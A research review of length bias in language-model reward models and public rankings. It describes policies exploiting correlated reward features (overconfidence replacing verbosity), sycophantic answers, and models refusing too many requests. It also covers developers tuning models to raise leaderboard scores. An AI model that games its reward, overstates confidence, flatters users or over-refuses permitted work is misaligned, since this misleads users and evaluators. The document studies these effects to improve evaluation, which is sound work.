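| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence is uninformative. With the strongest penalty, the policy was wrong more often and stated slightly higher confidence, and its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. All three changes were statistically significant, and none appeared without the penalty.

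Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, a reward model rewards several correlated superficial features, and a policy that can no longer earn reward from one exploits another. Confidence is a plausible substitute for length, because hedging takes extra words and a length penalty discourages it. The researchers also cite evidence that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it ends by stating greater confidence.

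This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty. Higher confidence accounted for only 4 of the extra 19 points, and lower accuracy accounted for the other 15. Dropping a hedge doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so something else must have lowered accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence more strongly among the new policy's answers, and they did not count refusals, which could also lower accuracy.

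They also looked for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because a length penalty could favour it. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. But in the GRPO runs, raising the penalty did not significantly change the share of right answers that the policy abandoned after a user questioned them, which was 58%, 65% and 60% as the penalty rose.

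### Why fixed answers cannot reveal the substitution

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it picks the better one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the testers know the real quality of every answer.

A simplified version of their proof uses a reward that adds up three features of an answer: length, confidence and quality. Each is measured in standard deviations, only quality matters to users, and the correction deletes length from the sum. In the earlier bell-curve example, a reward for length raised the average length of the policy's answers. It also shifts every feature that is correlated with length in the reference model's answers. Deleting the reward reverses these shifts, so

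change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

and the same formula holds for quality. The table sets β to 1 and varies only the reference model.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confidence |
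| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the substitution row, the reference model's long answers tend to be hedged, so the reward for length had been keeping confidence low, and removing it lets confidence rise. All four rows have the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any score calculated from these is also the same. The rows differ in the answers the policy goes on to write.

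The proof shows that such cases can exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the reference model. If they do, and β is known, testers can weight each answer in proportion to exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate is poor when that policy favours answers that the reference model almost never produces.

The definition of substitution is also broad, since it includes a change in the second feature in either direction if quality doesn't improve. A correction that made the policy less overconfident without changing quality would therefore count as substitution, although most developers would welcome it.

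Tests of ranking accuracy also don't detect changes of scale. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. Answers might then lengthen less only because the whole reward is weaker, so shorter answers in an experiment may not prove that length bias was the cause. This is less of a concern for *Loose lips sink ships*, which normalised its rewards before PPO, and for GRPO when it divides by the spread of scores in each group.

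Lamparth and colleagues also found a gap of this kind in a published correction, post-hoc calibration. On AlpacaEval, it nearly eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length, but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt. In three reward models, it turned a slight preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23. On GSM8K, the AllenAI reward model's correlation instead rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and the accuracy of the solutions it selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The comparison used one untuned setting of the calibration, and the method that did better came from *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth co-wrote.

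### What evaluators would have to measure

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a correction on the answers it produces. Researchers would use the original and corrected reward models for best-of-n selection or a short reinforcement learning run, then report the change in real quality. The quality measure should not share the reward model's criteria, because a judge with the same preferences would approve of the same exploits. Researchers should also track features the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

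Given the proof, researchers should also report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, to reveal any change of scale. They should repeat the test with at least two reference models from different families. If quality falls, they should also try weaker versions of the correction. If quality improves at half strength, that would suggest the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers quality, the correction has probably removed useful information along with the bias.

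By this standard, none of the 30 published works in the team's survey reports enough to certify success. Five show real quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the team's own re-tests. Twelve others report better quality in the policy's answers but don't measure enough of the other features, and the remaining 13 don't measure how the quality of the policy's answers changed. This missing evidence doesn't mean that all 30 failed. Even a study that reported everything the team asks for could rule out substitution only among the features it measured.

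### How far the GRPO result generalises

The clearest harm appeared when the penalty pushed answers well below their average length before training, which was 192 tokens. A penalty of 4 brought the average to 188 tokens, roughly cancelling the growth from training. TriviaQA accuracy was 52% (95% interval: 47% to 57%), statistically indistinguishable from the 56% without a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues regard this result as an intermediate stage that four runs were too few to confirm. At a penalty of 8, answers were 11% shorter than before training and accuracy fell to 41% (95% interval: 29% to 52%), so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

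A fixed penalty also differs from a corrected reward model. The researchers set the penalty's strength without estimating how much this reward model favoured length, so the stronger setting may have overcorrected and created a bias against long answers. The loss of accuracy would then come mainly from the overcorrection, and the small rise in confidence would be a side effect. Testing a model trained with a reward model like ODIN's on the same questions would help to separate these explanations.

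The experiment used one policy with 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of prompts. There is some support from larger models. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, applied a similar fixed penalty in PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates still declined late in training, and the policies had begun to refuse too many requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare their frequency with a run that had no penalty, so it's unclear whether the penalty caused them. Both results are weak evidence about the largest systems, whose developers combine many rewards and can monitor factual accuracy during training.

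### What the older results still support

Substitution doesn't undermine the claim that the reward affects length, because the policy still writes less after the correction, even if it also becomes more confident. The PPO runs in *Loose lips sink ships* and the GRPO run by Zhao and colleagues are therefore still evidence for that claim. The evidence is weaker where a correction also changed other properties of the reward, as the small model in *Loose lips sink ships* probably did.

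The claim that shorter answers are as good is less secure. The older studies relied on human raters, AI judges and other reward models, any of which may also rate confident-sounding answers higher. Chen and colleagues compared answers of equal length, which removes the advantage of being longer but not the advantage of sounding confident. They also ran four benchmarks and found no loss from reinforcement learning, but MMLU and their version of TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, which can miss the kind of loss that appeared on TriviaQA.

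## Length in deployed assistants and public rankings

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini with a different reward, but they can measure how long the answers are, see how voters and AI judges respond to length, and read what developers publish about their aims. This evidence concerns the finished product, so it is only indirect evidence about the training that produced it.

### How much assistants add to a short answer

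In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) sent 76 models the same 304 English prompts, each of which needs only a very short answer. Of these, 60 are vague or meaningless, such as "help" or "42", 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient, such as "George Orwell" for who wrote *1984*. They counted how many characters each model wrote beyond the length of that answer, took the median for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians. They sent no system prompt and did not count hidden reasoning or formatting symbols.

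The table gives the excess in characters for eight of the models.

| Model | Average | Vague prompts | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
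| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, added the least of all 76 models, so RLHF doesn't inevitably make a model verbose. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to add more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which means release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Unrelated data would give a correlation at least this strong about 12% of the time. The test is too early to include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which joined the public ranking site Arena in September 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

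Answer length can vary widely among one company's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added about three times as much text as Claude Opus 4.5, so knowing that Anthropic uses constitutional AI doesn't help predict how long a Claude model's answers will be. The same model can also be brief with one kind of prompt and verbose with another. GPT-4o added little to factual answers but nearly 400 characters to a line of code. GPT-5.2 did mostly the opposite and added most to its answers to vague prompts. A reward model that favoured length equally for all prompts would explain this pattern poorly, but one whose bias varied with the prompt could explain it, as could the example answers used in supervised training.

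Hidden reasoning had no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer. Turning it on barely changed the excess length for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but halved it to 215 characters for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled it from 267 to 800 for Qwen-Plus. In one example, Olmo 3.1 32B Think reasoned for several hundred words about the prompt "1", then told the user in eight words that they could ask it anything.

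These measurements capture verbosity better than a plain token count because they compare each response with a sufficient answer. But the researchers set those answers by internal review and did not ask users how much more they wanted to read. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote more than 300 words when asked who discovered penicillin. Few people would want all of them, though some might want to know that Howard Florey and Ernst Chain turned Alexander Fleming's discovery into a drug. The measurements also don't cover requests that need a long answer.

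### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A developer can gain from verbosity if a public ranking rewards it. AlpacaEval originally ranked models by their raw win rate against a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced the correction that many of the training studies use. Like OpenAI's 2020 regression for summaries, it adds a length term to the formula for the judge's choices:

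P(model preferred) = σ(model term + φ tanh(d/s) + question term)

The length difference d is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens, so an enormous difference has little more effect than a large one. The researchers fit φ, the strength of the length effect, separately for each model. The question term accounts for some questions being harder for the baseline than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probability over all 805 questions.

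They tested the correction by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates against the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo with no added instruction.

| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
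| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Changing one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by more than 40 percentage points. Correcting for length reduced that range to about 10 points. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, either because they left out something useful or because the correction was incomplete.

The correction also changed the ranking of real models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a raw win rate of 15.8%, compared with 34.9% for an open model from Snorkel whose answers were more than twice as long. With length controlled, GPT-4 had 30.2% and the Snorkel model 30.0%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, and Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's length bias. But OpenAI and Anthropic also used preference training, so the method alone cannot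 explain why their models wrote less.

The researchers argue that the corrected ranking is better because its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the AI judge overvalued length compared with human voters, but it can't show whether the voters overvalued length too, because Arena's scores at the time weren't adjusted for length.

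### Style control on Arena

On Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site began as Chatbot Arena, run by the research group LMSYS, and it ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the formula: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The length feature is

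(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

which LMSYS then normalises. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. If the normalised feature has a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of otherwise even contests, close to the 55% in the earlier example. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS controlled only for formatting. Much of the apparent preference for lists therefore probably came from the length of the answers that contained them.

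In August 2024, controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from sixth place to eleventh, Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth. Arena still makes such corrections, though not on every leaderboard. In August 2025, it made the uncorrected formula the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that the chat rankings used the control by default. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases in votes cast during ongoing conversations: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to the emotional tone of answers.

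### How equal length can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models each compete against a baseline whose answers average 200 tokens. Model X averages 400 tokens and wins 60% of the time. Model Y averages 200 tokens and wins 55% of the time. Model X ranks first by raw win rate.

X's 60% win rate corresponds to a total of ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, inside the σ function. Its length difference, on the scale that LMSYS uses before normalising, is 200/600, or 0.33. If the fitted coefficient on that scale is 0.9, length contributes 0.30 of the 0.41. Removing it leaves 0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%. Y's answers are as long as the baseline's, so its win rate stays at 55% and it ranks first.

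Like the 2020 regression, this calculation can overcorrect. If half of the 0.30 came from facts that users needed, a fair correction would remove only 0.15. X would then have a win rate of 56% and stay ahead.

LMSYS acknowledges that a worked explanation, for example, may make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and says it hopes to run randomised trials. According to Borisov and colleagues, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, fully correcting for length removes credit for some information that readers wanted, although they may not have needed all of the extra information.

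The correction can also hide faults that make answers short. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes some of that model's wins over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its use of lists, and others to Claude refusing too many requests. Refusals are usually short and usually lose. Unless the regression has a separate term for refusals, it can attribute part of those losses to length and so raise the score of a model that refuses often.

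Dubois and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of this problem. They kept the GPT-4 answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalising large values of φ reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

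A developer can also tune a model's response length to raise its length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested a LIFT-trained Llama 3 8B model with different word limits, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

### What users choose in real conversations

Arena visitors often write prompts to test models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) instead describes a ranking based on people's ordinary use of a chat application. The application occasionally offers users a second answer from another model. They can choose either answer or declare a tie, and the conversation continues from the winning answer.

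These users also chose longer answers more often. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When the difference is that large, the shorter answer may have failed to do the task. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 moved from second to joint first.

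The same analysis found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with careful thought, or that something the analysis left out may explain the result. Users are unlikely to want the delay itself, and the positive coefficient for length may likewise reflect a preference for some other feature of long answers.

The participants are not typical of all users, either. Nearly 89% had a college degree, and their median age was 31. But about 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons, so the results don't come mainly from enthusiasts.

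A vote also measures only which answer a user prefers when two appear side by side. The comparison makes it obvious when one answer lacks a detail that the other contains, but a user who saw only the shorter answer might never miss it. Neither Arena's votes nor Scale AI's measure whether people read to the end, found what they needed or remembered it later. Borisov and colleagues cite two studies that favour brevity. Juneja and colleagues (2024) found that people prefer simple explanations for simple events, and Chou and Hsu (2021) linked lower mental effort in chatbot conversations to more positive attitudes. The first study concerns explanations of search results and the second predates ChatGPT, so both give only indirect evidence about current assistants.

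Users' behaviour may be a better guide than their votes for some tasks. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The ranking uses signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. A user who downloads the finished file shows at least some interest in the result, however long the accompanying message is.

### What developers say they want

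OpenAI's instruction to be thorough but efficient, quoted earlier, comes from the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024). The document distinguishes rules, which developers and users cannot override, from default behaviours, which they can. The instruction on length is a default. Thoroughness and efficiency may conflict, so the instruction could justify either a long answer or a short one.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets a target for length but gives no evidence that training achieved it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* notes that when OpenAI published the first version, it said it would explore how far models could learn directly from the text. Readers could not yet assume, therefore, that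 the sentence on length had affected any model's reward.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about its own document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it says plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, a forum copy of Anthropic's announcement, Claude uses the constitution to create several kinds of training data. A principle could affect answers through this data, but this account doesn't measure any principle's effect on length.

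The 16 principles in the 2022 system did not mention length. A later list from Anthropic (2023) has more than 20 principles, and under one of them the judge should prefer the response that is easiest to understand and gives "clear and concise answers". The effect of that principle would depend on how often the judge applied it and on whether the others favoured longer answers.

We can't tell from Borisov and colleagues' measurements whether these aims succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the briefer models in their test, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the more verbose, with an average excess of 333 characters. If both models had the same written aims, something else must account for most of the difference. A fair test of a principle would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the principle and one without it.

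### Settings, versions and undisclosed rewards

The length of a deployed assistant's answers depends on more than the model. The developer's system prompt can set the length, as in Claude Code, and a token cap can cut an answer off. Some models also have a verbosity setting or a switch for hidden reasoning. In their full results, Borisov and colleagues label pairs with reasoning on and off, but none with different verbosity settings, so the effect of those settings remains unclear.

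A model may receive instructions even when testers don't send a system prompt. In the Olmo example, the model's reasoning refers to a system prompt containing a sample greeting, although the researchers hadn't sent a system prompt. The hosting software may have added it by default, or the model may have made it up. Either way, the brief reply may reflect that text more than any learned preference for brevity.

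The version of a model that people vote on in Arena's public rankings may differ from the one the company releases. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a company may choose its model's system prompt and test several unreleased versions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised "to optimize for human preference", and that it would add the public version separately. Arena didn't say in the statement whether the customisation affected response length.

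Votes may also influence later training. Arena shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models. A company could use this data to train a reward model, which might then learn the voters' preference for length. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that benchmarks become easier to distort as they grow in importance. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's factual claims, including its count of open models. The public record doesn't show how much any leading developer has trained on these votes, or whether the developer corrected them for length first.

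Researchers can already compare successive training stages for open families such as Tülu 3, whose developers release a model from each stage. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the companies would have to give researchers access to the SFT model and every later version, so that they could test each one on the same prompts with the same settings. That would show when answers grew longer. To find out why, researchers would also need the reward models and preference pairs. They could pad the assistant's own answers and check whether the reward model scores them higher, then repeat the relevant training stage with a reward corrected for length.

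The companies are also best placed to study how answer length affects users. They could randomly assign people to shorter or longer answers and record follow-up questions, completed tasks and later recall. The trial should vary only the length of the visible answer, not the hidden reasoning, since a model that reasons less may also make more mistakes.
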